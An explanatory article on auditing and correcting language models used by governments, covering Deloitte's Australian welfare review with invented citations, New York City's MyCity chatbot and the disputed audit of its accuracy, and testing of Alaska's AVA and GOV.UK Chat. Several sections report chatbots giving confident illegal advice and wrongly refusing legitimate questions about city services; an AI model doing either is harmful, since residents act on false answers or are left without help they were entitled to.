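# Auditing and correcting language model outputs in government

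## What it means to audit and correct a deployed language model

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to an input. Government bodies use language models to answer questions from the public, summarise case files and draft records, and most of them rent the model from an outside company. An audit is a documented examination of such a tool against stated criteria, by someone able to report that it fails. A correction is a change made in response to an observed error. An audit or correction must specify what it covers, because residents and caseworkers deal with a deployed system that includes the model, its instructions, source documents, filters, interface and human checks. Any of these parts can introduce an error, and the people who notice it often cannot change the part that caused it.

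### From a question to an answer

Suppose a resident asks a benefits agency's online assistant whether she can work ten hours a week and keep her payment. The interface passes her question to software that the agency or its vendor runs. The vendor sells the system to the agency, while the developer trains the model and may be a different company. In many systems, the software then searches a chosen set of documents, here the agency's guidance, and picks the few passages that best match the question. This step is called retrieval. The software combines the passages, the resident's question, and the system prompt into one text and sends it to the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that goes in front of every user's input.

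The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the weights, which are numbers the model learned in training. This process does not look up facts. If the earnings limit is in the passages, the model will usually reproduce it. If not, the model may still produce a figure that looks like an earnings limit. That figure is a hallucination if neither the source material nor real-world facts support it. Separate programs called filters may then block or replace the answer before it reaches the resident, or a caseworker who should check it first.

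A wrong earnings limit can have ordinary causes that all look the same on the resident's screen. The guidance page may be out of date, the search may have picked the page for another payment, or an instruction to be brief may have made the model leave out the exception that applied.

| Layer | Who can normally inspect it | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and logs | Vendor; the agency too, if it holds the logs | Vendor, or an agency that built its own system |
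| System prompt | Whoever wrote it; a developer's own instructions may stay hidden | Agency or vendor for their part, developer for its part |
| Retrieval | Agency for the documents, vendor for the search software | Agency edits the documents, vendor adjusts the search |
| Model weights | Developer alone, unless it publishes them | Developer; others by fine-tuning, where the developer allows it |
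| Filters | Vendor and developer; the agency mostly sees their effects | Vendor or developer, sometimes the agency through settings |
| Human check | Agency | Agency |

Fine-tuning, in the fourth row, is further training of an existing model on selected examples, which changes its weights or adds new ones. An agency that rents a closed model usually has only black-box access, which lets its staff send inputs and read outputs. The developer keeps white-box access, the ability to inspect the model's weights and internal activity. The agency can therefore correct outputs most effectively through its own documents and staff.

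### Correcting an output, a system or a model

Correcting an output means fixing one piece of text, as when a caseworker rewrites a sentence in a summary or a department withdraws a page. Correcting the system means changing something around the model, such as the prompt, the document collection, a filter or the rule about who checks what. Replacing one model with another also counts as correcting the system, because the old model's weights don't change. Correcting the model means changing its weights. Correcting an output protects whoever reads that text, while correcting the system or model can also protect people affected by later outputs, though someone has to test whether it does.

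A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government shows the difference between auditing and correcting unusually clearly. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies automated penalties to people on welfare. The contract was worth A$440,000 and the report ran to 237 pages, according to an Associated Press story in Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The department told Region, a Canberra news site, that it had published the review on 14 August 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of and attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. The book did not exist, and Rudge alerted the press.

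Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed to one use of a language model, a ChatGPT-based tool that analysed computer code and ran on the department's own cloud account. Deloitte's team also used generative AI outside that agreement, at the publishing stage. They gave ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house platform, MyAssist, the report's source list and draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in a set style. They also used the tools to shorten a summary of a federal court case, *Amato*. MyAssist used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models and ran in a private cloud that Deloitte managed. The department could in principle have examined the code tool on its own account, but it had no comparable access to MyAssist.

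On 26 September Deloitte delivered corrected documents and a list of its changes, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released. Deloitte had amended footnotes and reference entries, revised the *Amato* summary, tidied the prose and added a note about the agreed code tool. The list includes no disclosure of the tools behind the false references and no change to those tools. The findings and recommendations stayed the same. These changes corrected only the model's output. Editing the documents could not change the weights of GPT-4o, which belong to OpenAI, so the same prompt in the same tool could have produced another reference to a nonexistent book the next day.

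It is harder to tell whether Deloitte corrected the system. In its September letter, Deloitte described staff training in responsible use and a review of the AI output that had caught some errors and missed others. Six weeks later its chief executive wrote to the department to apologise, and in that letter Deloitte (2025) accepted that its people had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The repair depends on what went wrong. Deloitte needs a stronger procedure if reviewers followed the existing one and still missed an invented book, or better enforcement if they skipped it. In the apology, Deloitte promised "appropriate actions" without naming any.

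Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment, for which the department had requested A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the price. A year later, Western Australia's government also sought a refund from Deloitte, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Deloitte had used generative AI in a A$166,000 study of university mergers, and the study cited sources that do not exist. This shows the same kind of error in a second Deloitte document, but it doesn't prove that the firm did not learn from the federal correction, because it is unclear whether Deloitte wrote the study before or after that correction.

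### The steps of an audit

An auditor first has to define an error, and the definition determines which problems the audit finds. Staff at the employment department checked the footnotes before publication. In an email of 1 July 2025, included in a set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), they listed a dozen formatting faults, mostly broken links and misplaced page numbers, but did not ask whether the cited works existed. After the press enquiries, staff rechecked each reference and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required". Their sheet has about 140 entries for the final report, and they marked roughly a third of these for review.

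That third is a poor measure of the error rate because "review required" covered both Crawford's non-existent book and lesser problems, such as misspelt names and a position paper that its publisher had since updated. Staff could not find, or declared non-existent, about twenty entries, or some 15%. The right figure depends on the purpose, since a court would care about the missing works and a copy editor about all the flagged entries. An audit disputed the accuracy of New York City's MyCity chatbot, and such a dispute is much harder to settle when nobody has written down beforehand what counts as accurate.

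The next step is to draw a sample. The department did not need one because staff could check every footnote in the report, but a public chatbot has no fixed set of answers to check. Auditors usually draw questions at random from logs of real use, since questions that staff invent tend to reflect what staff already know to ask. Rare but serious topics need their own samples, because the overall error rate can be low even when the system often gets those topics wrong. If one query in twenty concerns debts, and the system gets a fifth of those wrong but answers everything else correctly, the overall error rate is only 1%.

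The answers then have to be graded, and graders are inconsistent. On the department's sheet, the same article by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, cited in identical words, is marked "Review required" at footnote 73 and "Accurate" at footnote 81. An ombudsman's report cited with the wrong number also received both marks. A written grading guide helps, and so does having two people grade part of the sample independently. Grading also has to cover the right parts of the document. The sheet dealt with references, but the most serious error was in the body of the report, where Deloitte attributed to a federal judge a statement that does not appear in her orders. A journalist found that error five days after Deloitte had assured the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list.

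Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, computer scientists at Harvard, argue in ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025) that summaries are harder to grade than answers. An agency can test question answering by preparing questions with known answers and measuring how often the system gets them wrong, but a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still do harm by omission. In their example, a caseworker relies on a summary that leaves out the client's care for a chronically ill relative, and so misjudges the client's time and money. Which omissions matter depends on the reader's task, so they argue that tests before launch can only flag problems and that a pass should not give confidence. They want tools that show the user what the summary left out, grouped so that patterns are easy to notice. The argument is persuasive for open-ended summaries, and they concede that enough testing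 could establish trust for narrow and highly procedural ones. Checking for omissions does add work for a caseworker who was using the summary to save time, and Doshi-Velez and Glassman call making that check easy enough the core challenge.

Once the answers are graded, the auditor can estimate an error rate, to which the arithmetic below applies, and then trace the causes. To trace a wrong answer, the auditor recovers exactly what the model received and changes one layer at a time, for example by supplying the correct passage by hand, to see whether the answer becomes correct. This works only if someone kept the system prompt, the retrieved passages, and the model's version and date. Deloitte's explanation identifies only the task that went wrong. It is plausible, because a model that receives half a citation and an instruction to complete it will tend to produce the other half. But the letter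 includes neither the prompts nor the raw outputs, so an outsider cannot check the explanation. The report itself does contain some evidence. Two references, one of which staff marked "Accurate", end in a garbled string of repeated site names and plus signs that looks left over from links copied out of a chatbot's answer.

The last step is to make a correction and test again. The new test has to check for the original fault and for regressions, which are answers that were right before the change and wrong after it. Even a corrected document can need correcting again. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review behind the September version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the report described the result as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but the court summary had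 also been rewritten. On 3 February 2026 the department replaced that version too, to make further corrections.

### Why one run of a question is not enough

The software usually picks each next word partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same question can therefore get both right and wrong answers, even if the system hasn't changed. If a question has a 20% chance of a wrong answer, a single test run will miss the fault 80% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 10% of the time.

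Testers also need to run each question several times to distinguish faults that produce the same error rate. An assistant that fails every time on 5% of questions has the same error rate as one that fails 5% of the time on every question. The first probably has a gap in its documents that somebody can find and fill, but the second has no particular question to fix.

Repetition has limits, though. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, splits the uncertainty in a test score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from variation in the model's answers. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part, so one hundred questions run ten times each are not equivalent to a thousand independent tests. In his worked example, where the chance of a right answer is spread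 evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The same caution applies to questions that resemble each other, such as one question in ten phrasings or ten languages. Miller calls these groups clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the margin of error that accounts for clusters was about three times as wide as the naive one. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

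He also warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can even make the estimate less precise. An auditor should test at the setting the public gets.

### How many answers an audit needs

If a share *p* of *n* independent answers is wrong, the standard error of that error rate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. For example, if 15 of 300 answers are wrong, the error rate is 5% and the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 2.5% and 7.5%.

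The formula breaks down when the test finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero even if the sample is small. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is close to 3/*n*. For 20 correct answers the bound is about 14%, slightly below the 15% that 3/*n* gives, and for 300 it is just under 1%. An agency with 300 correct answers and no errors can therefore claim only that the error rate is under about 1% for questions like those it sampled. If the assistant handles 100,000 questions a year, it could still give nearly a thousand wrong answers. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

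Showing that a correction worked takes a larger sample, because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose an agency changes its system prompt and hopes that errors have fallen from 5% to 2.5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size (statisticians call this 80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. With a separate random set of questions for each version, the required number per version is

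(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ 0.025²,

which comes to about 900. The agency would expect 45 wrong answers before the change and 22 or 23 after it. With 300 answers per version it would detect a true halving only a little more than a third of the time, so a good repair would often look like no repair at all.

Testing both versions on the same questions can reduce the number needed. With separate samples, one version may draw more of the questions that are hard for any version. Using shared questions removes this difference, and only the questions on which the versions disagree carry information. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever they are practical. The reduction depends on which answers change. If the new prompt corrects half of the errors and causes no regressions, about 310 shared questions are enough. If it corrects 3.5% of all answers and makes 1% wrong,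 for the same net gain, about 560 are needed. If errors before and after the change are independent, pairing gives no reduction and the agency still needs 900.

The formulas do not account for one risk of reusing test questions. Once the people who write the prompt have seen the questions, they can fix the answers one at a time, which raises the score even if the system handles other questions no better. Both versions can be tested on the same questions, but the people making the repair should not see them until it is finished.

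## New York City's MyCity chatbot and the audit that disputed its accuracy

New York City ran a chatbot for business owners from autumn 2023 until early 2026. Within six months, reporters found that it gave illegal advice, and the city repaired it several times. In December 2025, the city's auditors and its technology agency published incompatible accounts of its accuracy, although both relied largely on the same records.

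### Launch and the first errors

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as a pilot on a new website, MyCity Business. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use In NYC* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including advice on how to avoid violations and fines. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the city's technology agency, managed purchasing, and the Department of Small Business Services supported the business content, according to New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. The city used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and another company, Nuvalence, also worked on the tool.

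On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, published its tests of the chatbot in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. According to the chatbot, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash, and employers could take workers' tips. City or state law forbids all three, with a minor exception for landlords who live in small buildings. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, then asked her own questions, and the chatbot answered that a landlord may lock out a tenant and may charge any rent. Reporters found similar errors in other languages.

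Ten of The Markup's staff asked the MyCity chatbot the same question about vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer, though one reporter had received the right one at some point. If the ten runs were independent, the chatbot probably answered this question wrongly at least 74% of the time (at a 74% error rate, ten wrong answers in a row would occur about 5% of the time). That looks more like a fault tied to one topic than a small chance of error on every question.

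OTI's spokesperson, Leslie Brown, replied that the site had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". She did not state how many answers were wrong, so her claim is compatible with almost any error rate. In the fuller statement in Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), she added that the site told users to check responses against the links provided, but The Markup found that answers often came without links.

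### Why the tips answer was wrong

In *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, Wilkins reprints the chatbot's answer about tips, which included its reasoning. The chatbot said that an employer can take a cut of workers' tips and cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. According to that information, employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to the employer, who must report them in turn. The chatbot wrote that the employer may "therefore" take a portion of the tips.

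The cited rules on who must report tips have no bearing on who may keep them. New York's Department of Labor prohibits employers from taking any part of an employee's tip, as Quartz pointed out. The order of the answer may also matter, because the model wrote "yes" before citing the rules, and a sentence starting with "therefore" was then a likely continuation whether or not the reasoning held.

The model clearly failed at the last step, because it should have answered that the page didn't settle the question. But the rest of the system may have given it nothing better to work from. The ban on taking tips is a state rule, and the chatbot drew on city pages for businesses, so its document collection may not have included the ban. If it did, the search may have matched "tips" and "employer" to the wrong page. The system prompt may also not have instructed the model to decline when the passages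 didn't answer the question, or the model may have failed to follow that instruction. A filter that compares answers with their sources could have caught the error, but only by checking each sentence, because the first half of the explanation matched its source.

Giving the chatbot the state's rule by hand and asking again would separate most of these causes. If the answers became correct, the fault would lie in the documents or the search, and checking whether the 2,000 pages contain the rule would show which. If the answers stayed wrong, the prompt or the model would be the likely cause. An outsider could not run this test. Most plausibly, the search returned a page on a related topic and nothing stopped the model from drawing a conclusion from it. Quartz also asked about tips and got a similar answer, so the error was probably not a one-off.

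A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was working with the city to make the outputs "accurate and grounded on the city's official documentation" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Grounding means tying an answer to supplied documents. The chatbot's answer about tips was already partly grounded, but in a page about something else, so grounding would not have been enough unless the supplied documents included the relevant one.

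### The repairs of 2024 and 2025

The city's first visible fix was to the interface. The original page had a small note that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the story, the city described the chatbot more prominently as a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes, as they recount in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*. The new warning was on the page around the chatbot, and apparently either nobody had added it to the model's instructions or the model did not follow them.

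Adams said his staff had given the whole story to the technical team so it could fix the errors. Entrepreneur tested the chatbot a week after the story and found that it answered several of the reported questions correctly. But it still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16, and still answered that stores could go cashless. Offenhartz reported that, in the same week, the chatbot responded to new questions by suggesting that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites.

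This is roughly what one would expect if staff had corrected the reported answers one at a time. It could also reflect a broader repair still in progress, and a handful of press questions aren't enough to tell which. Either way, the published examples were no longer a useful test once the people making repairs had read them.

The city also narrowed the chatbot's scope. By April 2024 its homepage carried a warning that its knowledge was limited outside the city's business topics, Brick Underground reported. In September the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, described further changes in testimony to the City Council, available as an automatic transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). OTI had changed the system without correcting the model itself: it had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, updated the safeguards, and added a message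 telling users when a question was outside the chatbot's purpose.

Fraser gave the council no error rates from before and after the upgrade. When he was asked when the upgrade had happened, he deferred to a colleague, who deferred to someone else, before they settled on "this summer". The date matters because comparing the two versions requires knowing which one gave each answer. Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member questioning him, said people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before.

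His one piece of evidence was that his staff had looked up every time anyone had asked one of the reported questions and had found very few cases beyond the reported ones. Such a search can show how many people met a known error, which helps in deciding whom to warn. But it can't find errors that nobody has reported, and it can easily miss the same question worded differently. The logs may also have been incomplete. According to the chatbot's page in March 2024, the city would delete data within 30 days, apart from reviewing questions to improve the answers. If staff followed that policy strictly, most of the questions from the first five months were already gone.

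In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope again by adding articles from 311, its general information line, on subjects such as parking and rubbish collection. Fraser had given the reason the previous autumn, saying that more than 70% of calls to 311 needed no response from a city agency and that a chatbot could take some of them (citymeetings.nyc, *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality*, 2024).

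### What the auditors tested

Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller and so its chief auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* on 30 December 2025. A small part of the report covers the chatbot, and most of it concerns the wider MyCity programme, on which the city had spent more than $100 million.

The auditors asked twice whether a restaurant could put out its trash five feet from its property line. The first time, the chatbot replied that it had no information and that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics". The second time, it gave a detailed answer. They also asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful, but moving "kid" to the end of the sentence produced a full reply. Whether they wrote "NYC" or "nyc" also changed the outcome. The auditors concluded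 that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language might be worse off.

That concern is reasonable, but these tests support it less than they appear to. The auditors showed that the same question can fail once and succeed the next time, so a difference between two wordings may also be due to chance. Suppose the chatbot declines a question half the time, regardless of wording. Two wordings tried once each would then get different outcomes half the time. The auditors would have needed to run each wording perhaps ten or twenty times and compare the totals, and they don't report doing so. The repeated trash question avoids this problem because it is used only to show that results vary.

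The auditors' strongest evidence of unnecessary refusals came from OTI. In a weekly report, OTI's staff had analysed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered. Five of the 23 were about child care, including how to apply for it. The chatbot also failed to answer who the current mayor was.

The auditors don't explain how OTI chose the 48 questions, so the 23 refusals among them don't establish that the chatbot turned away 48% of all legitimate questions. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or around 250 a week. If all 48 came from one average week, the 23 refusals would be about 9% of that week's questions. That would be about a fifth of the 48% rate, but still a serious failure rate for a service meant to relieve a telephone line.

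### Whether the narrower scope caused the refusals

These refusals may be linked to the repairs of 2024. The city had limited what the chatbot would discuss, and the message users received gave a limit on its knowledge as the reason. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026) also reports that the city improved some answers but appeared to restrict the questions the tool would take.

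The evidence doesn't establish that the topic limit caused the refusals. Trash disposal, business licences and cash assistance are all city government topics, so a rule limiting the chatbot to such topics should have let these questions through. The trash question did get through on the second attempt, so either part of the system was applying the limit inconsistently, or the search sometimes found no suitable passage and the software showed the same refusal message. Users couldn't have told these faults apart. OTI had also changed the model and was still updating the documents behind it, and either could have affected refusals.

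The 2025 expansion further complicates the comparison because it changed what counted as an error. A chatbot for business owners that declines to name the mayor or explain child care is arguably working as intended. Once the city added general services, the same response became a failure. To show that narrowing the chatbot's scope had caused the refusals, OTI would have had to run the same legitimate questions with and without the scope rule, leaving the model and documents unchanged. Neither OTI nor the auditors report such a test.

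Narrowing the range of questions the chatbot answered might have been worthwhile even if it did cause wrongful refusals. An employer who gets no answer about tips can call 311, whereas one who gets a wrong answer may illegally take workers' tips. But a parent who gets no answer about child care may give up, so an agency has to count wrongful refusals separately from false answers and decide how many of one it will accept to avoid the other. Los Angeles had accepted a stricter limit from the start. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use language models.

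### Two accuracy rates from the same grades

OTI told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate from week to week. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 by dividing OTI's count of accurate answers by a different total, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They did not grade the answers again.

| Figure | Counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | Answers that OTI judged accurate | Prompts recorded |
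| 84.8% to 92.7% | Answers that OTI judged accurate | Questions asked |
| 71% | 50 negative ratings | 70 people who left a rating |
| About 2.3% | 50 negative ratings | About 2,200 questions asked |

Both accuracy rates can come from the same records. Suppose that in one week users ask 250 questions, OTI records 223 of them, and its staff judge 212 answers accurate. OTI's method gives 212 out of 223, or 95.1%, while the auditors' method gives 212 out of 250, or 84.8%. The rates differ only because the auditors include the 27 unrecorded questions in the total. The true rate could be anywhere from 84.8%, if the chatbot answered none of those 27 correctly, to 95.6%, if it answered all of them correctly.

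The auditors' figure is therefore a lower limit if OTI's grades are right. OTI's figure holds for all questions only if the unrecorded ones went about as well as the rest. Neither side explains why some questions went unrecorded, and which figure is more accurate depends on the reason. Leaving out spam and accidental clicks would be sensible, but leaving out questions that timed out or got no answer would hide the failures that the auditors were worried about.

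Both rates also depend on what OTI's staff accepted as accurate. The auditors object that OTI's calculation left out answers labeled "Room for Improvement", but they don't say how many there were. Neither side says how the staff graded refusals. Answering a question about trash collection with "I don't have information on that" makes no false claim about city law, but it is still the wrong response.

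OTI's claim of "nearly zero hallucinations" has a similar gap. It defined a hallucination as a false or fabricated response, including any answer based on content outside MyCity Business or 311. That definition covers true answers from other sources but not unnecessary refusals, so the chatbot could score close to zero while leaving many people without help. The auditors had another reason to doubt the weekly reports, because the one for August recorded no inconsistent responses even though their own repeated questions had produced some. Reviewing each answer once would reveal inconsistencies only if two people happened to ask the same question.

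### Ratings from users

The auditors and OTI also disagreed about which denominator to use for user feedback, though neither gives an error rate. Users asked roughly 2,200 questions in July and August but gave only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported that 71% of respondents were dissatisfied. OTI preferred to divide by all responses, which gave about 2.25%, although the auditors said its own weekly report had used the number of raters.

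The auditors rightly objected that OTI counted everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. However, their own percentage covers only people who chose to leave a rating, about 3% of the total if each rated one question, and unhappy users may be far more likely to leave one. If 220 of the 2,200 answers disappointed users, and 50 of those users complained while only 20 of the other 1,980 left praise, the city would have received the same ratings with a true dissatisfaction rate of 10%. If happy and unhappy users were equally likely to respond, the rate would be about 71%. Nobody can distinguish these cases using the ratings alone, even by collecting more of them in the same way.

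User ratings also measure satisfaction rather than accuracy. An employer who is wrongly told that he may keep some of his staff's tips has no reason to complain, while one who is correctly told that he may not may well press thumbs down. Ratings are better at catching refusals, because the user can see that the chatbot has failed to help. They are weakest at catching confident false answers like the ones reporters found in 2024. The sensible use of the 50 complaints was to read them and trace their causes.

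### The city's reply

In its reply of 19 December 2025, printed with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), OTI rejected all seven recommendations. Six dealt with matters such as project planning and contractors. The seventh was that OTI red-team the chatbot, which means making structured attempts to get it to fail. OTI answered that it already did this, reviewed the chatbot's responses every week, and adjusted the content when it found high-priority problems.

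OTI's best argument was that the auditors relied on isolated examples "without proportional context". The auditors had reported a few striking failures but not how many questions they had tried, and they acknowledged that their test results were "not projectable" to the chatbot's answers as a whole. OTI was also right that a generative system can respond differently to the same question, but that doesn't make the variation acceptable in answers about the law. A city can avoid it by using fixed text for its most common questions.

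The claim about red-teaming is weaker. OTI supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, and the auditors found that it lacked the detail to show whether the test had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. A test from that year would have examined GPT-3.5 and the original business pages, so it could not have covered the newer model or the material from 311. OTI's weekly reviews, by contrast, were current, and in July and August they identified language problems and inconsistent or inaccurate responses.

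The New York City Comptroller (2025) wrote in a short public summary that OTI "chose not to implement any changes" after the audit. This statement refers to OTI's response to the recommendations. During the audit, OTI told the auditors it had fixed some problems and updated the disclaimer.

The auditors could show that the chatbot failed, but OTI held the logs needed to measure how often. Neither side published a carefully graded random sample of 300 from all the questions asked. Such a sample would have been enough to distinguish 95% accuracy from 85%, but not to reliably distinguish 95% from 92.7%, the top of the auditors' range.

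### Removal

The chatbot closed soon after the audit, but the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gave reasons other than the audit. At a press conference in early 2026 about a $12 billion budget gap, he cited the chatbot as a possible saving, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He conceded that this would not close the gap. The Markup reported that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of running it was unclear, so it is unclear how much the city saved by closing it.

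Mamdani's spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and its partner newsroom The City and had suggested the chatbot as a place to save money. She didn't mention the audit in that account. The auditors had recommended more testing of the chatbot and a review of whether to continue, change or end the whole MyCity project, but had not specifically called for removing the chatbot. Their findings were public by then and may have influenced the decision, but the available statements don't show that they did.

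By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down. It posted a notice on the chatbot's page that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to the city's main website. The removal prevented further wrong answers but did not help anyone who had already acted on one. The notice, as Wilkins reproduces it, contains no warning about earlier advice.

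## How Alaska's courts and GOV.UK tested and corrected their assistants

The Alaska Court System and the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, each tested an assistant for more than a year before its general release, whereas reporters found faults in New York's chatbot after it had opened to the public. Both assistants are meant to answer only from official web pages, so testers can check each answer against those pages.

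### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) helps people who have no lawyer with probate, the court process that settles who receives a dead person's property. It explains the process and points them to the right forms. LawDroid, a legal technology company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, built AVA with a grant from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted AVA to do roughly what court staff do on the family law helpline, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

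The plan allowed three months for the work on AVA. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported that AVA was already in its final testing phase in February 2025. Almost a year later, Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant, told NBC News that the work had taken well over a year and three months. The court released AVA in January 2026 (Court Leader's Advantage, *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode*, 2026), and its website now offers AVA free at all hours.

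When testers asked an early version of AVA where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Souza said such hallucinations occurred with every model the team used, although AVA was supposed to draw only on its document collection. Martin worked to confine AVA to the relevant probate pages and keep it from searching the wider web, but the law school may well have come from the model's training rather than from a web page.

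Runyon also reports inaccurate inferences and inconsistent answers. The team corrected the system without changing the model itself. It assembled a document collection from the court's existing pages, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy and tone, and told the model to cite its sources, which made answers easier to check. It also removed expressions of sympathy because people who tried AVA were tired of condolences.

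To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about an estate. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then refined the responses to bring them closer to the approved content. The long version of *AVA Test Questions* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026) has 89 entries, including an exact duplicate of a question about leasing a fishing permit. Several entries have missing capitals and loose grammar, as real typing does. Others fall outside AVA's job, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me."

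Jeannie Sato, the court system's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that the team cut the list from 91 questions to 16 because running and grading them all took too long. She said the 16 included questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people were likely to ask often. The tests took up staff time, but the queries themselves cost little. Martin put the price of 20 queries at about 11 cents under one setup, so running all 91 would cost around 50 cents.

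Shortening the list removed some useful checks. The short version of Court Leader's Advantage's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) includes no request for AVA to act as a lawyer or handle a domestic violence case, so it can't show whether a change has made AVA answer questions it should decline. It also omits the question that led AVA to make up a law school. Sixteen right answers would also be weak evidence about the overall error rate. Even if the questions were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 17%, and the team chose them deliberately.

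The published accounts give no score for any round of testing, so an outsider can't tell how much AVA improved. Marz had said that it needed to be 100% accurate. By January 2026 she had lowered that goal, because inaccurate and incomplete answers had left her unsure that a chatbot could do the work of her human facilitators. That admission is probably more useful to another court deciding whether to build a chatbot than the 99% accuracy Runyon reports for a similar assistant in British Columbia, since Runyon gives no sample or grading method. Real use may provide better evidence. The court keeps transcripts and tells users, in Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, that outside organisations may audit the answers and publish a report.

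### The GOV.UK Chat evaluations

GDS built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. It has published more results than Alaska's courts have, but they are spread across several posts, and it isn't always clear how they relate to each other.

| Test | Participants | What GDS assessed | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited users | Answers and the pages retrieved for them | Accuracy below GOV.UK's standard; just under 65% satisfied |
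| Web pilot | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | No separate accuracy figure |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 users, 2,670 questions | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions | 64% satisfied |

Before the 2023 pilot, staff from across government tried to break the system and a dozen users tested it, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2024). Experts graded both the answers and the GOV.UK pages they were based on. A year later, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2024) announced a pilot for people who run businesses. This appears to be the web pilot in the table.

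*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the assistant's accuracy rose from 76% on the "earliest benchmark" to 90% in the latest figure. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many failures were answers that covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% is not a rate of false statements. The 90% is also hard to compare with New York's claimed 95%, which rested on an unclear grading standard.

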